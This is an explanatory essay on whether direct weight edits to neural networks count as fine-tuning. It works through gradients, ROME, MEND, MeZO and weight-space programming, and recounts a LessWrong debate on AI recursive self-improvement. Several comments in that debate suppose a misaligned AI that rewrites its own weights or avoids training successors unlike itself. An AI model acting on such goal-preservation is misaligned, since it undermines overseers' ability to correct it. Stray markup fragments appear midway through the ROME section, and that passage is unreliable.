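# When a weight edit counts as fine-tuning: gradients, data, locality and total computation as criteria

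## Two ways to change a trained network, and the claim that they are one

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a long list of numbers, called weights, that the operations use. Language models range from under a billion weights to hundreds of billions or more. Designers choose the operations, and training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network does well on examples. After that the weights usually stay fixed, and anyone who wants the network to behave differently, and can't achieve this by rewording the input, has to change them.

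One way to change a trained network is to train it more, which practitioners call fine-tuning. The other is to alter the weights without running the usual training procedure, which is a weight edit. Some people hold that these are the same thing. On this view, which we call the equivalence claim, every weight edit that improves a network at a task either is training or needs what training needs. Whether the claim holds depends on which feature of training it refers to, so it helps to look at a training run in some detail.

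### How fine-tuning works

A simple network might have two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output y. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, an input of 2 gives h = 2 and y = 6. Running the network from input to output is called a forward pass. A language model does the same with large matrices of weights and some nonlinear steps in between, and its output is a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next.

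Suppose the right answer for the input 2 was 10. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network was. A common choice here is the squared error, (6 − 10)² = 16. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word, averaged over a body of text. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small over all the examples. A lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare describes this adjustment informally: "we just mean we wiggle the values around in numerical space".

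Training uses the gradient to guide these changes. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. An entry can be estimated by changing its weight a little and recomputing the loss. For example, raising w₂ from 3 to 3.01 raises the output to 6.02 and lowers the loss by about 0.16, to about 15.84. Dividing the change in loss by the change in weight gives an entry of about −16 for w₂. But this method takes an extra forward pass for every weight, which is impractical for a network with a billion of them.

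Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the whole list in one sweep from the output back to the input, with about as much computation as one or two forward passes. In the example, the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 per unit of y. The output y changes at a rate of h = 2 per unit of w₂, so the entry for w₂ is −8 × 2 = −16. For w₁, the sweep goes back one more layer. The output y changes at a rate of w₂ = 3 per unit of h, and h changes at a rate of x = 2 per unit of w₁, so the entry for w₁ is −8 × 3 × 2 = −48. TensorFlow records the operations of the forward pass in order and then traverses that record in reverse, according to its *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation*. In PyTorch, another widely used library, a single command on the loss starts the backward sweep.

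Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient: new weight = old weight − η × gradient, where the learning rate η scales the step. With η = 0.01, the two weights become 1.48 and 3.16. The next forward pass gives about 9.35, and the loss falls from 16 to about 0.42.

A fine-tuning run on a language model repeats this many times:

1. Someone picks an already trained network with weights W₀ and collects examples of the wanted behaviour, for instance questions paired with good answers.
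2. The software draws a small batch of examples, runs a forward pass on each and computes the loss.
3. Backpropagation yields the gradient of that loss.
4. The optimiser, the part of the program that applies the update rule, takes one small step.
5. The software clears the old gradient and draws the next batch. From time to time someone checks the network on examples held back from training, and stops when it no longer improves on them.

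Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning uses scores in place of the example answers. The network produces its own answers, something scores them, and the scores feed into the loss. The weight updates are still usually gradient steps.

### What a weight edit is

A weight edit changes the full set of weights of a trained network from W to W' = W + ΔW, where ΔW does not come from the usual training procedure.

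A fine-tuning run of T steps ends in W₀ + ΔW, just as a direct weight edit does. For plain gradient descent, ΔW is −η times the sum of the T gradients along the way. Someone given only the weights before and after might not be able to tell which method was used. The difference has to lie in how someone arrived at ΔW or in what kind of ΔW it is.

The two-weight network shows how close an edit can be to fine-tuning. If w₁ stays fixed, the input 2 still gives h = 2, so w₂ must be 10 / 2 = 5 for the output to be 10. This edit, ΔW = (0, 2), took one forward pass and one division, used no gradient, and gives exactly 10. The resulting weights differ from those the gradient step produced, since many pairs of weights give the right answer here. But the edit used the same example as the fine-tuning step, with input 2 and target 10. It therefore counts as training if training means fitting a network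 to examples, but not if it means following gradients.

Much of the early interest in editing arose because networks go out of date. In a Stanford lecture, *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Mitchell (2022) gave the example of asking for the prime minister of the United Kingdom. The language models T5, BART and GPT-3 all answered Theresa May, who had left office in 2019. Retraining a large model to correct one name takes a lot of work and may disturb other answers.

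A closed-form edit handles such a fact roughly as the division above did. It treats one weight matrix as a lookup table and solves an equation once to find a change that makes the entry for the old fact return the new one.

An editor network is a second network, trained beforehand on many sample corrections so that it can output a ΔW for a new one. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) traces the idea of one network producing another's weights to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992, in which a slow network trained by gradient descent output the weights of a fast one. This method clearly involves training the editor, but not the network that receives the edit.

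One can also take a change from another model. If someone has fine-tuned W₀ into W_B, one can add the difference W_B − W₀ to a third model that descends from the same W₀. Common descent matters because of a symmetry that Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function that the network computes. Two separately trained networks may therefore do the same job with their neurons in a different order, and a difference computed in one ordering means little in the other. Han and colleagues report that some methods for merging models first line up the neurons.

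Lastly, a person or a program can write the change. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program p that takes a network's weights W and some knowledge I about the task and computes W' = p(W, I) without gradients. Copying a finished ΔW into an independently trained network did not reproduce the gain, but rerunning the program on that network did, roughly as the symmetry would suggest. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent added new neurons and attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words). Such additions still fit W' = W + ΔW if the new weights are treated as having been zero in the original network. Both studies are examples of what has been called, since November 2026, weight-space programming, in which a language model reads and rewrites another network's weights directly or through programs it writes.

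### The exchange on LessWrong

The equivalence claim came up three and a half years before those experiments, in a broader argument about recursive self-improvement. On 6 April 2023 DragonGod, a student of theoretical computer science, posted the question "Is 'Recursive Self-Improvement' Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?" on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about advanced AI.

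Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves itself, and the improved version, being better at this kind of work, improves itself again. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky based an influential forecast on this idea. He imagined a "seed AI" that could read its own source code, find the inefficient parts and rewrite them. For example, if it invented a better algorithm for storing memories, it could install that algorithm in itself. He described a fixed improver with y = m × t, where the same amount is added in each period, and a self-improving AI with dy/dt = m × y, where the rate of improvement is proportional to the level already reached and growth is exponential. He expected self-improvement to lead to an abrupt jump in capability.

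DragonGod, who claimed no technical grasp of machine learning, thought deep learning had made this picture largely obsolete. A seed AI was supposed to have readable, modular code, but the capable systems of 2023 were enormous tables of weights that a search-like process had produced, with no obvious parts to take out and improve. An AI could still help people train its successor, but training each generation of large model would cost tens of millions of dollars or more, which would limit the speed of the whole loop. In the notes to the post, beren, whom DragonGod had consulted, similarly argued that the computation available for training would be the main bottleneck, because almost every route to self-improvement seemed to need training experiments.

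Weight editing looked like a possible way around this. A model that could rewrite its own weights as a programmer rewrites a file would not have to wait or pay for a training run, and it might avoid some of the uncertainty of training. One commenter in the thread observed that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might be reluctant to train a successor because it would have trouble ensuring that the new model shared its goals. Editing may not avoid this problem. Another commenter argued that checking whether a weight change preserves a property such as the system's values is probably about as complex as the weights themselves.

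The relevant branch of the thread began with a commenter who expected AI systems to become very good at predicting what an edit to a model's weights would do, just as they can become good at predicting how proteins fold. The commenter thought it at least possible that these systems would then directly create circuits, which are groups of weights that carry out a particular piece of reasoning.

The reply contains an early form of the equivalence claim. The commenter did not think one could get the information in a gradient update "without actually running that computation (or something equivalent to it)". One would presumably also need empirical feedback, meaning the value of the objective on particular inputs. The commenter found the idea of a system that predicted the right updates without this feedback fanciful.

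The reply shifts the argument from predicting the effects of edits, which the first commenter had discussed, to predicting gradient updates, which are only one kind of edit. The exact solution in the two-weight network was not a gradient step. The reply covers that case only through the words "or something equivalent to it", and how much it claims depends on how broadly one reads them. The demand for feedback is harder to get around, because even the one-line division required knowing that the answer should be 10.

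The next reply returned to the proteins. Its author thought that working out how a protein folds without simulating the physical interactions sounded just as fanciful, yet learned predictors now do this well. The author also said that people were already changing models by hand, and linked to an experiment on a maze-solving network. The experimenters added a vector to the network's activations during the forward pass and left the weights alone, so their method is closely related to a weight edit but not quite an example of one. The protein analogy shows that a learned predictor can sometimes replace a long computation. It gives less support to the idea that such prediction requires no earlier work, since the protein predictors learned from many structures that laboratories had already worked out.

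A third position was that editing might be possible but probably wasn't worthwhile. The commenter who held it suspected that predicting the results of edits would take more computation than fine-tuning the model, either on the task directly or to use suitable tools. The reason was the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that in AI research general methods that use more computation have tended to beat methods built on human insight into the problem. Thinking carefully about which weights to change seemed to this commenter to be another method that relied on human insight.

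For DragonGod's question, the doubt about computation matters nearly as much as the claim of impossibility. An AI that needs ten times as much computation to edit its own weights as to fine-tune them has found no shortcut. But the two arguments make quite different claims about weight edits. The argument from gradients is about what any successful edit must contain, while the argument from computation is about a quantity that could be measured, though nobody in the exchange offered a measurement.

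The commenters were also relying on different features of training. The objection to the protein analogy appealed first to the gradient computation and then to feedback on particular inputs, which is a kind of data. The third position appealed to computation. People who edit facts have a further feature in mind, since for them the attraction of an edit is that it changes one thing and leaves the rest of the network alone. That makes four candidate criteria for when a weight edit counts as fine-tuning:

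- Gradients: the edit counts if its maker used gradients of a loss to find it.
- Data: the edit counts if its maker used examples of the task, or information drawn from them, to find it.
- Locality: the edit counts if it touches many of the weights, or alters much behaviour that it was not meant to alter.
- Total computation: the edit counts if finding it, including all the analysis of the network, took as much computation as fine-tuning would have taken.

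## What would make the equivalence claim trivial, false or informative

The equivalence claim has an "or" in the middle: an improving edit either is training or needs what training needs. Training needs at least two things, information about the wanted behaviour and computation. So the claim has three readings:

- Process: every improving edit goes through the same kind of procedure as training.
- Information: every improving edit draws on as much information about the task as training would need for the same improvement.
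- Computation: every improving edit costs about as much computation as training would cost for the same improvement.

None of these readings implies the next, but they are easy to confuse because an ordinary fine-tuning run involves a process, information and computation together.

### Process, information and computation come apart

Even if every improving edit were a run of gradient descent, that would not establish how much information each edit needed, because gradient descent can run on one example or a million, and the result depends heavily on what the examples contain. Li and colleagues tested a network on SCAN, a benchmark that involves translating short commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The network had seen the command "jump" only by itself, and it got none of the combinations right. Fine-tuning on that one command and 64 familiar ones produced a net gain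 of at most 1.21 percentage points. Fine-tuning on commands generated from SCAN's grammar, which contains the rule for combining them, raised accuracy to 99.6%.

Two different processes can also use the same information. Li and colleagues gave the same grammar to a language model, which wrote a program that edited the network without gradients. The edited network got 99.8% of the combinations right. The program changed 257 weights, whereas training on the generated commands changed 152,718. This is close to a controlled comparison, though the language model also had knowledge from its own training.

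Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared the two processes on examples instead of a rule. They had four frontier language models edit weaker ones on six tasks. In most runs the editor measured how examples in the prompt shifted the weaker model's internal state, then wrote that shift into the weights so that the model could do the task without examples in the prompt. For all but one editor, the edited models were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, but they did worse when the wording changed. The editors could also make up their own task examples, which adds information. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the examples provided, only the strongest editor still performed about as well as fine-tuning. The evidence that editing matches fine-tuning when both use strictly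 the same information is therefore weaker than the paper's title might suggest.

Equal information doesn't imply equal computation either. In the two-weight network, the direct edit and the gradient step used the same single example, but the edit reached the target with one division, whereas gradient descent hadn't reached it after one step. In a large network the edit might save much more computation, but working out which equation to solve could also take more computation than the fine-tuning run.

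*Position*, a paper on models that generate weights for other networks, says that these models reduce computation by orders of magnitude, often with results that match fine-tuning. *Generative Modeling of Weights* examines four well-known methods of this kind and finds that they mostly reproduce the trained networks they learned from, or at best interpolate between them. If that holds more widely, generating each new set of weights takes little computation, but the information in it comes from earlier training runs. Whether this counts against the computation reading depends on whether the computation in those runs is attributed to the new weights.

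### The triviality argument

There is a short argument that the equivalence claim has to be true:

1. A weight change that someone picks without any information about the wanted behaviour can improve the network only by luck.
2. So if an edit improves the network and luck doesn't explain it, the procedure that chose the edit depended on information about the wanted behaviour.
3. Training is any procedure whose choice of weights depends on information about the wanted behaviour.
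4. So every improving edit that isn't due to luck is training.

The first premise is nearly a definition of luck, but one can attach a number to it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define the solution density δ(m) as the probability that a random change ε raises a network's score s by at least m:

δ(m) = P[ s(W + ε) ≥ s(W) + m ]

Each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation, 0.005 in these measurements. A change drawn at random from this distribution succeeds with probability δ(m). If δ(m) were 1 in 100 and an editor succeeded nine times out of ten, the editor would almost certainly not be choosing changes at random.

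Gan and Isola found that the density of helpful random weight changes is tiny in small models but rises steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family of language models, which they tested from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Random guessing therefore works better in large models than one might expect. But the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others, so choosing the right one still takes information about the task.

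A possible exception is a change that helps with almost every task, such as repairing a damaged weight file, which someone can do without knowing which task matters. But the repair still requires information about the undamaged network, so the second premise holds if "information about the wanted behaviour" includes this.

The equivalence claim depends mostly on the third premise, which is a definition. Under that definition, dividing 10 by 2 to find w₂ was training, and so is working out the weights of a tiny network on paper from a table of the outputs it should give. Guess and check also counts. Gan and Isola drew up to 5,000 random weight changes, scored each on a small set of problems and kept the best, and they label this phase "Training" in their description of the algorithm. The label seems natural enough there, but choosing one guess out of 5,000 can carry at most log₂ 5000, or about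 12, bits of information from the scores into the weights. The wide definition puts that choice in the same class as a run over millions of documents.

The conclusion is true on this definition, but it rules out no possible result. Let C_edit be the least computation that an edit needs for some improvement, and C_train the computation that fine-tuning needs for the same improvement. The conclusion holds whether C_edit / C_train is a thousand or a millionth. DragonGod asked whether an AI could avoid the computation that training runs need by using some other kind of self-improvement. For weight editing, the answer depends on that ratio, which the triviality argument does not help to estimate.

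Alternatively, one can define training as backpropagation over a dataset. The process reading is then a definite claim, but a false one. Because it covers every edit, a single counterexample refutes it. The division in the two-weight network is one, and the 257-weight edit on SCAN is a less artificial example. But this refutation also leaves open how much computation an edit takes relative to training.

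To be informative, the claim has to specify a quantity and a bound. For example, it could be that installing a new skill by editing always takes at least a tenth of the computation needed to install it equally well by fine-tuning. Someone could test this by measuring both. A similar claim about information would need a way to count information, for instance in labelled examples, and would have to cover cases where the editor gets a rule instead of examples.

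### Two errors that mirror each other

A defender of the equivalence claim may argue for it using the wide definition and then apply it as if the narrow one held. They might say that an AI that improves its own weights must rely on some feedback about what works, so it is training itself, and that since training a large model costs tens of millions of dollars, an AI can't improve its own weights cheaply. The first step works only on the wide definition, but the cost figure is for long runs of backpropagation over large datasets. The LessWrong commenter who said that one needs the gradient computation "or something equivalent to it" may not have meant this, but the phrase can be read that way.

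Editing without gradients can take as much computation as training with them, so a critic can't conclude from one gradient-free edit that editing avoids the computation training requires. Gan and Isola's guess-and-check method, which uses no gradients, matched or beat standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods in most of their comparisons, but they gave every method the same amount of training computation. In the main experiments, their method also combined 50 edited networks by majority vote, so answering a question took 50 times the computation of a single network. The method can save waiting time, because the guesses can all run in parallel, whereas the standard methods went through hundreds of steps in sequence.

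The same caution applies to the best-known edit of November 2026, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% without gradients. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra also analysed the weights in a Python environment and could use up to 50 rounds of forward passes.

### What people call editing and what they call training

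It would be convenient if one could go by the names that researchers give their methods. But the names often point the wrong way.

The forum post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes ordinary gradient descent as an outer algorithm that "edits" the inner one, the trained network. One commenter described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI about as capable as humans on a variety of tasks. In the comments, one participant suggested that the central disagreement was whether a reasonably efficient AGI could do without "autonomously" editing its weights after training. This participant thought it could, but also expected developers to keep updating deployed systems in training loops, perhaps every few days.

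Another commenter objected that such updates might happen by self-supervised learning, where the training targets come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. This commenter would already count that as a system autonomously editing its weights. The first participant was willing to accept that usage and wasn't sure it affected any later disagreement.

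By that point both sides could accept the forecast that gradient updates would happen after deployment, perhaps with no human involved, and they disagreed only about what to call them. Someone in the thread asked a more useful question about how continuous these updates would be with the original training. The system might continue gradient descent at a lower learning rate, or it might use a different update mechanism that it had learned. An observer with access to the system could tell which one it used.

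A similar confusion surrounds SEAL, a method that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built around what they call "self-edits". The name suggests a model that rewrites its own weights. In fact a self-edit is a text that the model writes, containing training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. The method has two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, typically a list of things that follow from the passage. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on this text then updates the model.
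2. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that led to the best answers, so the model gets better at writing them.

The model's context never includes its own weights, which Zweiger and colleagues say would be infeasible. Gradient descent applies every self-edit by training small add-on matrices, which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning.

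The results show how much the data can matter when the process stays fixed. Without any update, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote before reinforcement learning gave 39.7%, and adding ones it wrote afterward instead gave 47.0%. The model had become better at writing its own training data. This could matter a good deal for self-improvement, but it isn't evidence that a model can change its weights without a training run.

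A follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system updates itself to do better at a task. The definition allows arbitrary code, including code that edits weights directly, but the study let the model choose only training data and settings for next-word-prediction training. Its self-edits are therefore also instructions for fine-tuning runs.

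*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) calls its method fine-tuning, although the method uses no backpropagation. It tries random changes to billions of weights, about 30 variants at a time, and adjusts the weights according to how well the variants' answers score. Classifying methods by name alone would therefore put SEAL with the edits and evolution strategies with training, which is backwards if training means backpropagation.

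### Six test cases

It is easier to see what a criterion does by trying it on a fixed list of weight changes:

- (A) Someone fine-tunes a network on labelled examples with Adam, a common optimiser that uses past gradients to set the step size for each weight.
- (B) Someone rewrites one fact in a language model with a closed-form edit.
- (C) Someone improves a network with evolution strategies, by trying random weight changes and moving towards the ones that score well.
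- (D) Someone adds another model's fine-tuning difference to a network, so that W' = W + (W_B − W₀).
- (E) A language model writes a program that changes 257 weights to install a stated rule, as on SCAN.
- (F) A fault flips one random bit in the memory that holds the weights, and the network happens to get better.

Nearly everyone would agree that A is training and that F isn't, provided F is a pure accident. If someone flips thousands of bits in turn, scores the network after each flip and keeps the best result, they are using guess and check, which belongs near C. A single accident will also rarely have much effect. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping the sign bits of random weights, which turns 0.3 into −0.3, for instance, typically has a negligible effect on performance.

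The wide definition counts A to E as training and excludes only F. The narrow definition includes A and excludes C, E and F. D is harder to place because somebody ran backpropagation over a dataset to get the difference, but on another model.

### What a useful criterion has to do

A criterion must at least classify A as training and F as something else. The wide definition passes this test, so passing it can't be enough.

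The answer also shouldn't change when someone renames the procedure or rewrites the code. *Iterative RandOpt*, an extension of the guess-and-check method, uses random weight changes to find good solutions to problems and then trains the original model on those solutions. It could be described as a search through weight space or as a method related to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model generates many answers and trains on the correct ones. A criterion should give the same answer under both descriptions. The method's developers acknowledge the connection and say that they "don't mean to reinvent or rebrand" the older family of methods.

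Rewriting is harder to guard against than renaming. A rule that forbids the library command for backpropagation would not cover a program that carries out the chain rule by hand, or one that nudges each weight and recomputes the loss, as in the step from 3 to 3.01 in the two-weight network. Li and colleagues closed this gap by excluding all three ways of optimising a network's outputs. But one program can fine-tune a network and save ΔW to a file, and a second program, which only does addition, can add the file's contents to the weights. Any criterion about how someone found an edit therefore has to specify how far back in the edit's history it applies, which is partly why D is on the list.

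People should also be able to apply the criterion without knowing how well the edit worked. Otherwise they may be tempted to count the successes as edits and find reasons to exclude the failures. Even careful experimenters can have difficulty with this. Li and colleagues limited each session of their language model to scoring 8 candidate edits against the labelled examples, but they decided how to count candidates only after reading two of the sessions. Under their rule, those sessions had scored 5 and 6 candidates. Both had scored 9 if one includes the tests that the rule leaves out, which used the labels but changed no weights. Li and colleagues disclose all this, and the rule may well be sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had fixed it in advance.

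Finally, the criterion has to support the conclusion drawn from it. Someone who wants to know whether editing could speed up self-improvement needs a criterion about computation. Knowing that an edit used no gradients does little to show whether changing one fact will disturb others. There may be no single criterion that serves both purposes, in which case one can say whether a weight edit counts as fine-tuning only after specifying the purpose of the classification.

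### Criteria on the process and criteria on the finished weights

Gradients, data and total computation describe how someone arrived at ΔW, while locality describes the finished weights or how the finished network behaves. Anyone who has both W and W' can check locality by counting the changed weights, or by running both networks to see which outputs differ. Checking the other three criteria requires a record of how the edit was made.

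Li and colleagues used both kinds of rule. They capped the share of weights that a program could change at 20%, which one can check from the weights alone. To enforce the ban on gradients, they ran an automatic audit and read the code. In the code, they found three exploratory sessions that had used finite differences, the nudging method, to set the size of their edits, and they excluded these from their main results.

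An edit to 257 weights could have come from training, because fine-tuning can be confined to any subset of the weights. Gradient descent can update only those 257, and several of the fine-tuning methods that Li and colleagues used for comparison adjust only the last layer or a few small components. The number of weights changed therefore doesn't show how the edit was made.

A good score is also weak evidence of how someone found an edit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a language model that had to read weights without running any code, and found that it relied more on local arithmetic and prior expectations than on tracing how the weights work together. This result is a reason not to take a better benchmark score as a sign that the editor understood the network, since a search could have found the same edit. Two people could also end up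 with identical weights, one by fine-tuning and the other by writing a program. A criterion based only on the finished weights could not distinguish these cases, but one based on the process could count only the first as training.

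## Gradients: edits that contain them and training that does not

Under the gradient criterion, a weight change is training if and only if it is computed from gradients of a loss. This requires a loss that scores the network's output, a procedure that calculates how that loss responds to small changes inside the network, and a ΔW that depends on the result. Most practitioners fine-tune this way, so the criterion is a natural one to try.

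Using gradients as the criterion classifies some methods differently than people usually do. The best-known method of editing facts runs gradient descent before it changes any weight, and several methods that their developers call fine-tuning never use backpropagation.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the usual example of a closed-form edit and therefore of case B. In the paper's illustration, the edit makes a language model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

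Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Each of its layers contains attention heads and a small two-layer network, the MLP, that processes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. To find where the model recalls facts, they ran it on 1,000 factual prompts, added noise to the subject's name, and then restored individual internal values to their noise-free values. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs there. This search uses only forward passes. They also tried integrated gradients, which uses gradients to attribute an output to parts of a network, and found it less informative.

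The edit itself changes the second matrix W of one middle-layer MLP. This matrix is the lookup table: a key vector k goes in and a value vector Wk comes out. ROME has three steps:

1. Find the key. The model reads 20 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and k is the average of the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. This takes forward passes only.
2. Find the value. The program looks for a vector v that would make the model answer "Paris" if W had produced v at that token. The loss is the negative log probability of "Paris", plus a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". Backpropagation gives the gradient of this loss with respect to v, and Adam adjusts v for at most 20 steps. No weight changes yet.
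3. Rewrite the matrix. The program solves once for the W' that sends k to v exactly and disturbs the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C records how large the entries of ordinary keys are and how they vary together. Meng and colleagues estimated it once, from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The change has rank one because it is the column vector v − Wk times a row vector.

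The second step is an optimisation loop with a loss, backpropagation and the same optimiser as in case A. The loop differs from fine-tuning in that it adjusts a single vector and never takes a gradient with respect to a weight, but it gets its information about "Paris" in the same way. The results on the edited fact are also similar. On 10,000 factual questions, Meng and colleagues found that ROME installed the new answer 99.8% of the time, and that fine-tuning one layer with Adam did so 99.6% of the time.

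### An equation and a gradient step with the same result

The third step seems to contain no gradient. We can check this with a layer that has two weights and one output. Let W = (1, 0) and k = (3, 4), so the current output Wk is 3, and suppose the desired output is 10.

The change has to satisfy ΔW·k = 7. Many changes do, for example (7/3, 0). The smallest one, measured by the sum of squares, points along k, because any part at right angles to k makes the change larger without affecting the output. Since k·k = 25, the smallest change is

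ΔW = 7k/25 = (0.84, 1.12)

and the new output is 1.84 × 3 + 1.12 × 4 = 10.

One step of gradient descent on the loss ½(Wk − 10)² can make exactly the same change. The gradient is (Wk − 10)k = −7 × (3, 4) = (−21, −28), so a step size of 1/25 changes W by (0.84, 1.12). Smaller steps converge to the same total change. With step size 0.01, each step points along k and removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the steps add up to 7k/25.

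ROME's formula also uses C. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means that ordinary inputs tend to be larger in their first entry. Then C⁻¹k = (0.75, 4), kᵀC⁻¹k = 18.25, and

ΔW = 7 × (0.75, 4)/18.25 ≈ (0.288, 1.534)

This is also a gradient step, but the gradient is first multiplied by C⁻¹ and the step size is 1/18.25. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix before stepping is called preconditioning, and Adam does a version of it by giving each weight its own step size. Preconditioning helps here because the edit mostly avoids the first weight, which ordinary inputs use more. The squared disturbance to ordinary outputs, ΔW C ΔWᵀ, falls from about 4.08 to about 2.68, although the weight change itself is slightly larger.

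For a linear layer with squared error and a single example, the closed-form edit and a gradient step of the right size produce the same ΔW, so the result can't justify calling one of them training and the other editing.

The identity doesn't extend to whole networks. In the two-weight network of the first section, the division gave ΔW = (0, 2) and the weights (1, 5). The gradient there was (−48, −16), so a gradient step moves both weights. A step size of about 0.0118 also brings the output to 10, but the weights become about 1.57 and 3.19. The gradient step matches the edit only if w₁ is frozen and the step size is 1/8. Over many steps, the difference between training and the edit grows, because in a deep network each weight's gradient depends on the other weights and changes direction as they move.

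ROME still resembles fine-tuning. If its second step used one prompt and plain gradient descent, and C were the identity matrix, each update to v would correspond to one gradient step on W, computed at the last token of the subject's name. The closed-form rewrite would then apply the sum of those steps at once. Even then the match would be imperfect, because in fine-tuning the partly changed W would also process the other tokens in the prompt.

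text's absence of any, so none needs justifying.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The finished weights keep a trace of the edit that can reveal which subject someone edited, but not whether they ran backpropagation. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that the rows of a ROME change are all multiples of kᵀC⁻¹, and uses this in an attack that scores candidate keys by how well they line up with the edited one. A gradient step on a single example leaves the same kind of trace. The entries 0.84 and 1.12 are in the ratio 3 to 4 whichever method produced them.

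### Editors that take a gradient as their input

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced MEND, which trains an editor network that takes the fine-tuning gradient as input. They did this because ordinary fine-tuning on one correction tends to overfit. The model learns the corrected sentence but may get a rephrased question wrong or change its answers to unrelated questions.

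A gradient is an awkward input because of its size. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns it has 100 million entries. But for a single token, the gradient is a column times a row, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the layer and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. In the example above, u = (3, 4) and δ = −7. The editor therefore needs only 20,000 numbers. An edit goes as follows:

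1. A forward pass on the correction gives u for each layer that the editor may change.
2. Backpropagation gives δ.
3. The editor network turns u and δ into new vectors ũ and δ̃.
4. The program sets W' = W − α δ̃ũᵀ, where the step size α is also learned.

Mitchell and colleagues trained the editor by applying trial edits, checking whether the edited model answered a rephrased question correctly and an unrelated one as before, and backpropagating the resulting loss into the editor. At the start of training, the editor is the identity function, so ũ = u and δ̃ = δ. Its first edit is therefore an ordinary gradient step, and it then learns corrections to that step.

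Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMSEdit*, describe two successors and add a third. MALMEN handles many corrections at once. It works out the output change d that each correction calls for and then solves a single equation for all of them:

ΔW = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here the columns of U are the layer's inputs, the columns of D are the desired output changes, and λ keeps ΔW small. For a single correction, the formula approaches duᵀ/(u·u) as λ approaches zero, which is 7k/25 again if d = 7 and u = (3, 4). MALMEN thus contains both a backward pass and a closed-form solution. RLEdit trains its editor with reinforcement learning on long sequences of edits, and its training objective includes the loss on earlier corrections so that later edits don't undo them.

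EMSEdit runs backpropagation several times per correction. Li, Ji and colleagues had found that MEND's successors did poorly with little training data, and suspected that a single gradient didn't capture enough information. When they added backward passes to the existing methods, success on the edited facts generally rose and then fell, while damage to unrelated facts grew with every pass. Two passes worked best overall. Li, Ji and colleagues contrast model editing with "vanilla fine-tuning", but under the gradient criterion EMSEdit seems to be just a very short fine-tuning run with a learned update rule.

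### Estimating a gradient from forward passes

The criterion has just as much trouble from the other side. The nudging method of the first section needs an extra forward pass for every weight. A method that Spall published in 1992, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), changes all the weights at once in a random direction z and measures the slope along it:

estimate = [L(W + εz) − L(W − εz)] / (2ε) × z

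This takes two forward passes however many weights there are. With W = (1, 0), k = (3, 4), ε = 0.01 and z = (1, 1), the two losses are about 24.012 and 24.992. The slope is −49, so the estimate is (−49, −49), which is poor because the true gradient is (−21, −28). Another direction, z = (1, −1), gives a slope of 7 and an estimate of (7, −7), which is also poor. The average of the two estimates is the true gradient. In practice the directions come from a normal distribution, and the average approaches the gradient only gradually.

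Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* that this can work even with a billion weights, although the noise grows with the number of directions in which the weights can move. Their method, MeZO, takes a small step against the SPSA estimate, draws a new direction and repeats. It stores only the random seed that generates z, so it needs no more memory than running the model. On a 13-billion-weight model, it performed better than or within 1% of fine-tuning with Adam on 7 of 11 tasks, but it took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for Adam. It worked only when a prompt made the task resemble ordinary text prediction. Malladi and colleagues think that pretraining leaves the loss sensitive to relatively few directions, so the noise in the others matters less.

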